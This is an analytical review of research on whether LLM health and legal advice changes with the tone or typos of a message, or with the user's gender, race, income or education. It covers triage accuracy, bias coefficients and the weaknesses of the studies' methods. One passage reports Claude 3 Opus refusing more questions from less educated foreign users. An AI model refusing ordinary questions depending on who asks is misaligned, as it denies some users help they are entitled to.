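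The same study tested diagnosis on 1,333 medical exam and dermatology cases. Clinicians had written these cases, so the researchers left out the two changes of tone and used the other seven alterations. A model received each case in one of four forms: the written case, a conversation with a single question, a longer conversation, or a summary of the longer conversation. GPT-4 played the patient and could use only the facts in the case.

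The alterations lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 7 points on average. The smallest loss was 5.2 points, for exclamation marks in the written case, and the largest was 9.1, for stray spaces in the longer conversation. The average loss was 7.5 points for the written case, 6.9 for the single question, 7.6 for the longer conversation and 7.2 for the summary. These figures don't support Gourabathina and colleagues' conclusion that conversation amplifies the problem.

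The losses are also similar across alterations. Putting a written case in capitals lowered accuracy by 8.0 points, and swapping the patient's gender lowered it by 7.7. This pattern would fit models that lose accuracy after any edit to the text.

### Ten physicians and five later models

The 2026 study *Sense and Sensitivity* compares models with practising physicians. It contains 6,232 scenarios, each an original or altered version of one of 1,954 cases. The cases include the Reddit posts and cancer messages, exam questions, dermatology cases and short tests of clinical judgement. GPT-4o altered cases by swapping or removing the patient's gender, and by making the tone of the Reddit and cancer messages colourful or uncertain. The tone changes added at most one or two words or phrases per sentence, whereas Singh and colleagues retold whole cases in patients' voices. *Sense and Sensitivity*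 did not test spelling or layout.

The ten physicians, who averaged 12 years' experience, provided 7,356 annotations. The researchers treated the physicians' majority answer on the original version of each case as correct for all its versions. They put the three yes-or-no questions directly to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1-32B, MedGemma-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, ran each model three times and took its majority answer.

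On the original cases, GPT-4o gave the correct answer 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. The physicians had an advantage, because each one's vote helped decide which answer counted as correct. Always giving the most common answer would score 84% to 86%, depending on the question, and DeepSeek-R1-32B and MedGemma-27B scored lower than that.

The table shows accuracy on the original cases and the change in percentage points after an alteration. The last column covers only "stable" cases, in which the physicians' majority advice was the same before and after the alteration.

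| | Original cases | Colourful tone, Reddit | Colourful tone, cancer | Stable cases, average of four alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | −5.0 | −4.9 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −10.1 | −10.3 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −14.4 | −19.6 | −13.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −5.3 | −4.4 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −12.0 | −16.0 | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −5.3 | +1.6 | −1.3 |

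Across both sets of messages, colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.11 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.91. Random variation is an unlikely cause, because it should lower accuracy on the original messages by about as much as on the altered ones.

The physicians also lost about 5 points, although MIT News had reported in 2025, from the group's follow-up work, that such changes do not affect clinicians' accuracy. Part of the physicians' loss would appear even if tone had no effect on them, because those who read a colourful version had no vote on the correct answer. GPT-4o never had a vote, but it still lost twice as much as the physicians. Llama-3.3-70B lost about as much as they did.

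#### The check on stable cases

Gourabathina and colleagues kept only the stable cases, to guard against rewrites that had changed a message's medical meaning. This removed between 9% and 27% of cases, depending on the question and the alteration. All five models still lost accuracy on average, though MedGemma-27B lost very little.

With the restriction, GPT-4o's loss under colourful tone fell from 10.1 to 5.4 points, so about half of the original loss came from cases where the physicians' majority advice had also changed. Qwen2.5-32B's loss fell only from 15.9 to 14.8 points.

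DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 22.5 points on visits. The paper's summary gives 12.5, but its detailed results and its overall average for the model both imply 22.5. GPT-4o altered the messages in four ways, such as removing the patient's gender or adding a few hedges, and each alteration led to a loss of between 21 and 24 points. This similarity suggests that rewriting in general caused the loss, but the study can't confirm it because it didn't include a harmless paraphrase for comparison.

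The physicians' gain of 0.8 points reflects how the cases were selected. The selection kept only cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same, so their score could change only when one physician on a panel of three disagreed with the other two. A fair comparison would use one group of physicians to select the stable cases and another to measure how consistent physicians are.

#### Gender in the 2026 study

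MedGemma-27B was 8.5 points less accurate about visits for women than for men, which Gourabathina and colleagues describe as a disadvantage for female patients. But the women's cases were probably harder for this model for some reason other than the patient's stated gender. When the researchers swapped the genders, the model was still 5.5 points less accurate on the cases that had originally described women than on those that had originally described men. If stated gender had caused the gap, the swap should have reversed it. The gaps between women and men in the 2025 study could have the same explanation.

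### Towards care or away from it

According to the 2025 study, patients may miss care they need, while the 2026 study found that models may fill clinics with patients who don't need to be there. The same model can cause both problems. In one example from the 2026 study, a patient had stomach pain after a spicy lunch, and the physicians saw no need for tests. At first, none of the five models recommended tests, but all of them did once the message sounded less certain. In another example, a cancer patient had found swallowing difficult and painful for a week, and the physicians wanted a visit and tests. When the message sounded uncertain, every model except Llama-3.3-70B stopped recommending a visit or tests.

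Besides adding doubt, the rewrite in the second example suggested an explanation to the model by changing "Is this a side effect of my treatment" to "Is this likely a side effect".

#### What each study counted

Part of the conflict comes from the measures. The 2025 study reported changes away from care and did not report changes towards it. The missing figure can be worked out, because both published rates are shares of all cases:

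changes towards care = all changes − changes away from care

For colourful tone and managing at home, this gives 12.93 − 6.52 = 6.41 points. The tone moved the models' advice towards staying at home for some patients and away from it for others, in almost equal numbers. Typing errors mostly moved this advice towards care, with a shift of 6.05 points towards it and 0.96 points away. The next table gives the averages over all nine alterations. A negative number means the alterations produced fewer such changes than reruns did.

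| Decision | Away from care | Towards care | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage at home | 3.8 | 3.9 | Almost none |
| Visit | 3.3 | −0.9 | 4.1 points less care |
| Test, referral or other resource | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 points more care |

The published rates have margins of error of roughly one to five points, and only the fall in visits is clearly larger than the error. The study is best known for its results on managing at home, where the alterations made the advice less consistent but neither more nor less cautious overall.

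A suggestion to manage at home also doesn't reliably indicate reduced care, because a model can make it while still recommending a clinic visit and tests. The 2026 study's instructions to physicians included a melanoma patient with new joint pain, for whom the sample answer was "yes" to all three questions about taking painkillers at home, seeing the oncology team and considering blood tests.

#### Models, cases and questions

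The fall in visits still needs an explanation. The two studies used different models, but Gourabathina and colleagues' MedPerturb study makes this an unlikely reason. MedPerturb tested nearly the same four models as *The Medium is the Message*, on 50 cases from each of the same Reddit and cancer collections. These models were very cautious, advising managing at home about 37 percentage points less often than medical students did and recommending tests or referrals for almost every cancer patient. The choice of cases is also an unlikely reason, since all three studies drew on these two collections.

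A more likely reason is how the researchers obtained the answers. MedPerturb and the 2026 study asked the models directly whether the patient should be seen. *The Medium is the Message* let the tested model write an open reply, invited it to ask for more information instead of giving advice, and then used a small model to find the answer in that reply. If the reply to an altered message asked for more details and mentioned no appointment, the small model may have recorded it as "no visit". None of the three studies tried both methods on the same model with the same altered messages, so this explanation is untested.

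The two studies also used "colourful tone" to mean different things. In the 2025 study, it could mean adding "Oh god", which doesn't change the symptoms described. In the 2026 study, the prompt told GPT-4o to emphasise the symptoms slightly, and its sample rewrite added "really" to a sentence about arms that hurt after a sneeze. A model that recommends more care after that change may be responding to a description of worse pain.

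#### Whose judgement counts as correct

Clinicians' judgements determine whether a model's advice counts as unnecessary. The medical students in MedPerturb often disagreed with one another, so their view that the models were too cautious is weak evidence on its own. The physicians in the 2026 study agreed much more, with 92.7% agreement on the original cases. By their standard, too, most models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did. The errors varied by model. On whether patients could manage at home, Qwen2.5-32B recommended excessive care less often than several other models but missed more care that patients needed. On whether patients needed visits or tests, DeepSeek-R1-32B often made both kinds of error.

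People may respond to tone as well. In MedPerturb's cancer cases, most students agreed with the models about whether the patient should manage at home in 38% of the original cases and 94% of those with colourful language. The models had almost never advised managing at home for the original cases, so most of this change must have come from the students, who became far more cautious when the patient sounded upset.

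Gourabathina and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models were more sensitive to tone than the students were. They base this on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to one version of a case predicts the answer to the other. This measure is misleading when answers hardly vary. A model that answers "no" to every patient in both versions is consistent, yet its mutual information is zero, the same as for a model that answers at random.

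The three studies therefore do not show that emotional or untidy messages generally lead to either less care or more. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina and colleagues say they do not expect any particular change to occur reliably. There is stronger evidence that tone can change the advice, since GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B lost accuracy under both tones even where the physicians' majority view did not change. The evidence on spelling and layout comes only from the 2025 study and covers GPT-4 and three other models that are now at least two generations old.

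## Patients' gender, race and social circumstances

Researchers have added explicit labels such as "Black", "homeless" or "high-income" to patient cases while leaving the symptoms unchanged. In the largest study of this kind, published in April 2025, all nine models changed some of their recommendations. A February 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, found no significant effect of race, sex or barriers to care.

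### Early tests of GPT-4

The first tests of GPT-4 also had different results. *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* (Ito, Kadomatsu and colleagues, 2023) found no racial difference in GPT-4's diagnoses. *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases* (Zack, Lehman and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for patients from underrepresented racial groups. Both findings can be true, because a model can give two patients the same diagnosis but recommend a scan for only one of them.

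Some racial differences were smaller in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 predicted death for 56.5% of white patients and for up to 62.3% of patients in other racial groups, according to the systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking and Quantifying Racial Bias of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 projected more even treatment costs across races than GPT-3.5 but showed a similar racial pattern when predicting hospital stays. GPT-4 also gave no clear cost prediction in 29% of cases, against 16% for GPT-3.5, so it may have looked fairer partly because it gave fewer clear predictions.

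### A thousand emergency cases

Omar, Soffer and colleagues, most of them at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, ran the largest test, published in *Nature Medicine*. They tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases, half of them real and half synthetic according to AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI*. Each case had 32 versions that differed only in the patient's stated background. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations about how urgent the case was, which tests and treatment the patient needed, and whether to assess the patient's mental health.

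The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ (lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender and other sexual and gender minorities). They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as clinically indicated. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that the models recommended advanced scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further tests for low-income patients.

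An earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (2024), shows how much the size of the effect depended on the question. The researchers tested GPT-4o and eight smaller open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 families on 500 synthetic cases, each in 24 versions, one of them without a label. For each model, they measured how far each labelled group's average answer was from the average for the unlabelled patients, then averaged these gaps over all the groups. The table gives the results as percentages of the full scale for each question.

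| Decision | Largest average gap | Smallest average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health assessment | 25.0% (Qwen-2-72B) | 2.2% (Gemma-2-9B) |
| Treatment, from outpatient to intensive care | 2.4% (Phi-3.5-mini) | 1.0% (Gemma-2-27B) |
| Urgency | 2.3% (GPT-4o) | 0.7% (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Tests, from none to advanced imaging | 1.2% (Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2-72B) | 0.3% (Gemma-2-9B) |

The gaps for mental health assessments are far too large to be random variation, but some of the others could be. Omar and colleagues did not control for variation between repeated runs in this version. Suppose a model changes 5% of its yes-or-no answers when the same prompts are run again. Over 500 cases, its overall rate of "yes" will typically move by about 0.8 percentage points between two runs. The measure counts every gap as positive, so these chance movements do not cancel out when averaged. *Potential to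 perpetuate social biases in health care* tested Chinese models with labels for sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. It ran every prompt 25 times, a design better suited to this problem.

Combining the results from all nine models makes smaller effects easier to detect. In the combined results, patients labelled as Black, Native American, homeless or transgender were 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more likely to be classed as urgent. High-income patients got significantly more advanced testing and low-income patients significantly less. High income had its largest reported effect on testing in Qwen-2-72B, whose testing score rose by 7.4%.

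Some of the same researchers have since applied the approach to particular specialties. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) used simulated gastroenterology cases in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, and Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) used 100 synthetic emergency cases in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*. *Same child, different risk* looks for demographic bias in how models explain childhood obesity.

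#### How the researchers judged the differences

In the 2024 version, two physicians reviewed the cases in which at least five of the nine models recommended a mental health assessment only after a label was added, and found no clinical reason for an assessment in any of them. According to UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, the researchers also compared the models with doctors for the journal article, and the differences did not match what doctors would recommend. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) notes that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported differences of that size.

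One of the reviewed cases was a 45-year-old who had lower back pain after lifting a heavy box. Most models recommended a mental health assessment if the patient was described as gay, bisexual, non-binary or transgender, but also if described as heterosexual. "Heterosexual" had this effect in four of the five cases that Omar and colleagues printed. An emergency record seldom gives a patient's sexual orientation, so a model may treat any mention of it as relevant. That can't explain the whole effect, because the models recommended assessments about 32% more often for LGBTQIA+ patients than for heterosexual ones.

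The researchers also asked GPT-4o to explain 40 of these recommendations. In 30 cases it cited the patient's background, often arguing that mental illness is common in such groups and that doctors overlook it. When the researchers challenged it, GPT-4o withdrew 20 of those 30 recommendations and 4 of the other 10. The researchers did not report challenging any justified recommendations, so GPT-4o may have withdrawn some of these only because it was challenged.

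### Which labels could matter

GPT-4o's argument has some basis, since depression is more common among homeless and LGBTQIA+ people, but that doesn't settle whether a group average can justify treating an individual differently. Omar and colleagues accept that the models may partly reflect real differences in prevalence, but they consider the increases large enough to suggest stereotyping.

Of these details, housing is the best reason to change the answer, since a patient with nowhere to recover may need a hospital bed. Phi-3.5-mini's treatment score was 13.6% higher for homeless patients and Qwen-2-7B's was 7.7% higher, and part of that increase could be sound advice. But the scale went up to intensive care, which homelessness alone does not justify. The average score does not show whether the models recommended more hospital beds or more intensive care.

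Gender identity can be medically relevant too. A transgender woman who takes oestrogen may have a higher risk of blood clots, so a doctor should ask about hormones if she has chest pain and shortness of breath. A patient in one of the reviewed cases had these symptoms. The transgender label was a reason to consider a clot, but the models responded with a mental health assessment.

Income should not affect whether a scan is indicated. It can affect whether the patient can pay, which is a reason to discuss costs or look for a cheaper test that gives the same information, but the models had to say which tests the patient needed. The gap also doesn't show which group got the wrong advice. If the scans were unnecessary, the high-income patients got worse care, with extra radiation and a greater chance of a harmless finding that leads to more procedures.

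Race provides little information about most of the complaints in these cases. Where ancestry affects risk, as in sickle cell disease, a family history or blood test is far more informative than a racial label.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began the tests for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. At the time, the service ran on a version of GPT-5 mini. Several of the researchers, including Omar, had also worked on the study of 1,000 emergency cases, so the results are unlikely to differ because different research groups ran the studies.

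The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and the other with findings such as blood tests. They gave each of the 60 vignettes to ChatGPT Health under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's sex, and whether each of two statements was present. One statement described a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance or transport. The other reported someone else's opinion, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious."

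For each vignette, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency: staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department. Three physicians decided which level was right. In half of the vignettes, the borderline cases, they accepted two neighbouring levels.

The table shows two outcomes, under-triage and shifts. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the case requires, and under-triage rates cover only clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours. A shift is any change from the answer given to a white man when neither statement was added.

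| Detail | Under-triage in clear cases | Shifts in borderline cases |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else's opinion: absent / present | 17.9% / 13.4% | 3.3% / 13.3% |
| Barrier to care: absent / present | 17.0% / 14.3% | 7.1% / 9.6% |
| Race: white / Black | 14.3% / 17.0% | 9.6% / 7.1% |
| Sex: man / woman | 14.3% / 17.0% | 7.5% / 9.2% |

Only the effect of someone else's opinion on borderline cases was statistically significant. The under-triage rates by race are based on 19 errors in 112 answers for Black patients and 16 in 112 for white patients. The true rate for Black patients could plausibly be from 8 percentage points lower than the rate for white patients to 14 points higher. In the published *Peer Review File*, the researchers write that this wide range reflects "sparse events rather than demonstrated equity".

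One emergency vignette described a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood. When the vignette included test results, ChatGPT Health failed to send the Black patient to the emergency department in four of eight answers and the white patient in one of eight. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance more than a quarter of the time, so these answers are too few to show whether race affected them. When the vignette gave only symptoms, all 16 answers were correct.

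The borderline cases offer better evidence that these labels had little effect. Of the 240 answers to prompts without someone else's opinion, 30 were the reference answers for white men. The other 210 covered every remaining combination of race, sex and barriers. Only eight of them (about 4%) differed from the reference, and some of those differences may be random variation. However, the study's supplement explains that the prompts never described a patient as white, so the race comparison tests only the explicit label "Black".

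In one vignette, a 27-year-old described thinking about taking a lot of pills. Adding normal blood results to the message had a much larger effect than changing the patient's race or sex. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 conditions when the message gave only symptoms, and in none when it also included the blood results, even though normal results do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous.

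#### Criticism and replies

The most widely reported result was that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. That figure comes from 64 answers to four vignettes, which covered only asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. During peer review, the researchers added stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, and ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 answers.

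One reviewer in the *Peer Review File* also objected that the study tested less than its 960 prompts suggest. If race, sex and barriers seldom change the answer, 16 versions of a vignette are close to 16 repetitions of the same test. This weakens the estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, but not the finding on race and sex, since the reviewer's point depends on those details making little difference.

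In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the four emergency vignettes with six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used the version with a white man and no added statements. With the original prompt, which required a letter from A to D, the models under-triaged 17% of the time. When they reworded the cases as ordinary messages and let the models answer freely, the rate was 50%. It was 21% when the models answered the same messages with a letter.

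All of the free answers scored as under-triage advised the patient to be seen the same day, which the scoring placed in the category "within 24 to 48 hours". Many also told the patient to go to the emergency department if a further check gave a bad result. A single letter can't express such advice, so a test that records only letters could also miss differences between groups. For example, a model might give two patients the same letter but tell only one of them which warning signs to watch for.

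OpenAI told Pulse, a British publication for doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the model is continuously updated.

### When a friend says it is nothing serious

Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 for the effect of someone else's opinion on borderline cases, with a wide margin of error (3.7 to 36.6). The share of answers that shifted rose fourfold, from 3.3% to 13.3%, not twelvefold. The odds ratio calculated directly from those shares is about 4.5, while the figure of 11.7 comes from a statistical model that compares answers within the same vignette.

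Of the 40 shifts in borderline cases, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more. The added opinions included both false reassurance and false alarms, which the researchers analysed together, so the odds ratio does not measure the effect of reassurance alone. Of the 32 shifts that occurred with an added opinion, 30 stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable.

It is debatable whether a friend's opinion is an irrelevant cue at all. A friend in the same room can see whether the patient is pale or struggling to breathe, which the model cannot. A friend who knows only what the patient has typed adds nothing. Suppose that a patient has a 30% chance of an emergency, and that friends say "it's nothing serious" in 50% of emergencies and 70% of other cases. Hearing that remark should lower the estimate:

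0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 0.23

A fall from 30% to 23% could change the advice in a borderline case. It should not change the advice when the symptoms point strongly to an emergency, because a 90% chance would fall only to 87%. An observation, such as "she says I'm breathing faster than this morning", deserves more weight than a friend's conclusion. Alarm may also deserve more weight than reassurance, because relatives who know how a patient normally behaves can notice a change early. For this reason, doctors who assess sick children are taught to take a parent's worry seriously.

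By this reasoning, ChatGPT Health's shifts in borderline cases are not clearly mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 made a clearer mistake when Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave it all 16 versions of the symptom-only ketoacidosis vignette. It recommended emergency care in all eight versions that left out someone else's opinion, but in only one of the eight that included it. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than twice in a thousand tests. On the symptom-only asthma vignette, the count fell from five of eight without the opinion to two of eight with it. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 32 versions of the two vignettes, so its answer did not depend on race, sex, barriers to care or anyone's opinion.

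### Education, language and nationality

A user's education or command of English may be a reason for a model to word its answer differently, but not to change the facts in it. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested whether these traits also change the facts that models give. They put a short biography of the user before each question and varied the user's education, fluency in English and country of origin. The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all released by early 2024.

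The models answered less accurately when the user's biography described someone with less education or weaker English, and accuracy fell most when it described someone with both. Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer about 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with under 4% when there was no biography.

The questions came from two sets, one on school-level science and one on common misconceptions. They had fixed correct answers, so the researchers did not need clinicians to decide whether a changed answer was wrong. But they were not requests for personal medical advice, and few people give a chatbot a biography of themselves. The results show that a description of the user could affect whether these older models gave correct information, but not how often this happens in medical conversations.

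### Why the results differ

The study of emergency cases and the test of ChatGPT Health do not contradict each other on urgency. In the 2024 version of their study, Omar and colleagues found that certain labels raised the share of urgent cases by less than two percentage points. An effect that small is well within the range that Ramaswamy and colleagues could not rule out. A study would need about 7,000 independent answers per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in under-triage from 15% to 16.7%, and theirs had 112.

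The large effects that Omar and colleagues found concerned mental health assessments. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not ask about these or about scans, so their study could not have reproduced the most striking results. The way Omar and colleagues asked may also have enlarged the effect. A model asked whether a mental health assessment is "indicated" has to address the possibility, whereas a model asked for help with a sore back might never mention it.

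Both studies stated outright that a patient was Black, so explicit labels do not explain why their results on race differ. Such labels may help explain the results on sexual orientation, since even "heterosexual" could prompt an assessment. In ordinary use, a patient is more likely to reveal such a detail in passing, perhaps by mentioning a partner or a night in a shelter, but neither study tested indirect mentions like these.

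Newer models may also be less sensitive to labels. Young and Matthews' study included several of them, and race and sex had almost no effect. But a model's age cannot fully explain how sensitive it is. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2-72B both date from mid-2024, yet the average effect of labels on mental health assessments was more than ten times as large in Qwen. Young and Matthews' study asked about pain, so it does not show whether newer models have stopped recommending unnecessary mental health assessments.

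A patient's choice of model may affect the urgency of the advice more than any of these labels does. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged questions about breathing problems 4.7% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3% and Grok 4.1 13.3%. Among each model's 50 high-risk answers, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%.

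## Legal answers and the identity of the person asking

Researchers have tested legal advice far less than medical advice. The main evidence on whether legal answers depend on who is asking comes from Kearney and colleagues, who put 100 yes-or-no legal questions to two open models. Most other legal experiments change the identity of someone in the case, such as a defendant or a parent in a custody dispute, not the user.

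### Why legal questions are harder to use as tests

Because laws change, the right answer to a legal question depends on the date as well as the user's state. Kansas once limited compensation for harms such as pain and suffering to $250,000, but its supreme court struck down the limit in 2019. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 court papers based on the earlier law and asked whether Kansas had a limit. GPT-5 answered yes every time. That answer was correct for the experiment but would be wrong for someone injured in Kansas today.

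Some legal questions have no settled answer. Suppose that two friends who live in Nebraska crash their car in Kansas, and one sues the other in South Dakota. South Dakota's courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Earlier cases favour the state where both people live, but Posner and Saran doubt that a judge who chose Kansas would necessarily be wrong. *Caveat Lector* (2024) points out that each lawyer may answer according to their own understanding of the law, so a panel of lawyers may not resolve such a question the way a panel of doctors resolves a medical one. Models also give inconsistent answers on hard disputes. According to Posner and Saran, some of the models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested did so on as many as half of the questions.

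Legal disputes also have two sides, so an answer can favour the user and still be wrong. A tenant who is wrongly told that a rent increase is unlawful may refuse to pay it and face eviction. Users can prompt such mistakes themselves by asking questions built on false premises. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) found that models frequently gave genuine-looking answers to legal questions of this kind, so someone who asks how to use a right they don't have may get instructions instead of a correction.

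A user may want to know what the law says or what a court will do, and these can differ. Czech law treats mothers and fathers alike, but *Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026) cites official figures showing that mothers received sole custody in 64.5% of cases in 2024. A parent's gender is irrelevant to the question "What are my rights?" but could be relevant to "Am I likely to win?" If a test doesn't specify which question the model should answer, it may count an accurate prediction as bias.

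### How Kearney and colleagues measured the effect

Kearney and colleagues used conversations from the PRISM Alignment Dataset, whose participants talked to 21 models and reported their gender, ethnicity, age and other characteristics. The conversations averaged 3.4 turns. In some, participants chose the subject freely, and in others they had to discuss their values or something controversial.

The researchers placed each of the 8,011 conversations before every question in five domains:

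| Domain | Questions | What the researchers compared between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 102 | Whether the model recommended seeking care |
| Legal information | 100 | Whether the answer favoured the user |
| Government benefits | 100 | Whether the model called the user eligible |
| Politically charged facts | 132 | Whether the answer fitted a liberal or a conservative view |
| Salary | 100 | How much pay the model told the user to ask for |

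The two models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, each received about 800,000 legal prompts. One question was whether it was illegal for police to detain a user in Boston for refusing to answer their questions. The prompt allowed only "Yes" or "No" as an answer.

The researchers did not sample an answer. They read the probability that the model gave to each word and calculated

Probability of "Yes" = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

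Comparing the model's probabilities directly removes the random variation from sampling. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 62% after one conversation and 58% after another, the four-point gap is visible immediately, whereas detecting it from sampled answers would take thousands of runs. But any two conversations can lead to different probabilities, whoever wrote them, so the method relies on averaging over many people in each group.

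#### The sensitivity score and the bias coefficient

For each question, the researchers used a regression to test whether the probability of "Yes" differed between two groups, such as women and men, controlling for age, ethnicity and type of conversation. If the difference between women and men was statistically significant at the 5% level, they counted the model as sensitive to gender on that question.

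Sensitivity score = questions with a significant difference / all questions in the domain

This score ignores the direction of the differences. To measure it, the researchers first decided which answer to each legal question was "legally advantageous", meaning that it favoured the user over the other party to the dispute. If the user asks whether they can refuse to let an employer track their phone, "Yes" is the advantageous answer. Across the whole set, "Yes" was no more likely than "No" to be advantageous, so a model would not appear to favour one group just because it said "Yes" to that group more often.

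A second regression covered all 100 legal questions together. In simplified form, it was

ln(p / (1 − p)) = question's own level + b × group + controls

where p is the probability of an advantageous answer, "group" is 1 for the group under study and 0 for the group it is compared with, and b is the bias coefficient. If b is positive for women, the model gives women favourable answers more often than it gives them to men.

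### The legal results

Both models' answers varied with the user's gender and ethnicity in every domain. In some domains, answers to Black and white users, or to women and men, differed significantly on more than half of the questions. Answers to non-binary users differed from answers to men on roughly 10% to 20% of questions in every domain.

The bias coefficients for law show a less consistent pattern:

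| Users | Llama 3 70B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | More favourable answers | No bias reported |
| Non-binary people, compared with men | More favourable answers | No bias reported |
| Black people, compared with white people | No bias reported | More favourable answers |
| People of mixed ethnicity, compared with white people | No bias reported | Less favourable answers |

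These average differences are small. Kearney and colleagues plot the legal coefficients for ethnicity on a scale marked from −0.04 to 0.04, and those for gender on a scale marked from −0.1 to 0.1. A coefficient of 0.04 would raise the probability of a favourable answer from 50% to 51%, and one of 0.1 would raise it to 52.5%. Differences on individual questions could be larger.

Most of the Black participants came from Africa, and the analysis of ethnicity did not adjust for where people lived. Qwen3's result for Black users is therefore based mostly on Africans' conversations followed by questions about US law, and it may be weak evidence about Black Americans.

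#### Opposite directions in the two models

The researchers also compared the two models' coefficients across all groups, including those based on age, religion, education and region. In medicine, the coefficients were positively correlated (r = 0.68), so a group that Llama 3 sent to the doctor less often tended to be sent less often by Qwen3 too. The correlation was stronger for politically charged facts (r = 0.81). In law it was negative (r = −0.52), so a group that got more favourable answers from one model tended to get less favourable ones from the other.

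Kearney and colleagues don't explain the reversal. One possible reason is that the models did not answer identical questions. For each legal question, the researchers chose the city that made each model least certain, so Llama 3 might have answered about Texas and Qwen3 about Massachusetts. That can't be the whole explanation, because the medical questions also varied between models, in wording and in how long the symptoms had lasted, yet the models' biases agreed on those questions.

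The correlation is also less certain than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests, because the coefficients are not independent observations. Those for "Black" and "from Africa", for example, describe largely the same people. Even so, the results do not support a general claim that language models favour one gender or ethnic group in legal matters. Which groups benefited depended on the model, and averaging the two models would have hidden much of the difference.

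#### The other domains

In medicine, both models tended to recommend care more often to non-white users than to white users, but less often to users of mixed ethnicity. Qwen3 recommended care significantly less often to non-binary users than to men. Older people were less likely than younger people to be told to see a doctor about the same symptoms, although age is often a reason for more caution.

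Answering the questions about government benefits is close to giving legal advice, since eligibility depends on legal rules. Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified. Both also recommended lower salaries to non-white users than to white users, but the largest average gap was only a little over $400 a year.

### Limits of the design

#### Questions chosen for uncertainty

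Kearney and colleagues selected the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no answer is highest when "Yes" and "No" each have a probability of 50%. Small influences are easier to detect on such questions. If a conversation adds 0.2 to the log odds of "Yes", a probability of 50% rises to 55%, but a probability of 95% rises only to about 95.9%.

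The sensitivity scores therefore describe hard questions and probably overstate how often identity affects answers to ordinary ones. When a model gave nearly the same answer after every conversation, the regression often failed to produce an estimate, and the researchers counted that question as unbiased. A random sample of legal questions would presumably include more such questions.

#### Many significance tests

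At the 5% level, about five of 100 questions would show a significant difference even if identity had no effect. Scores above 50% are far higher than that. The scores of 10% to 20% for non-binary users are harder to interpret. If the 100 tests were independent, ten or more false positives would occur only about 3% of the time. But every question followed the same conversations, and few of the participants were non-binary. If several of them happened to discuss an unusual subject, that could affect the answers to many questions.

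With thousands of conversations, a statistically significant difference can also be very small. Suppose 4,000 conversations come from women and 4,000 from men, and the probability of "Yes" typically varies by ten percentage points between conversations. A gap of less than half a point between the two groups' averages could then be significant. The sensitivity score gives that gap the same weight as a 20-point gap.

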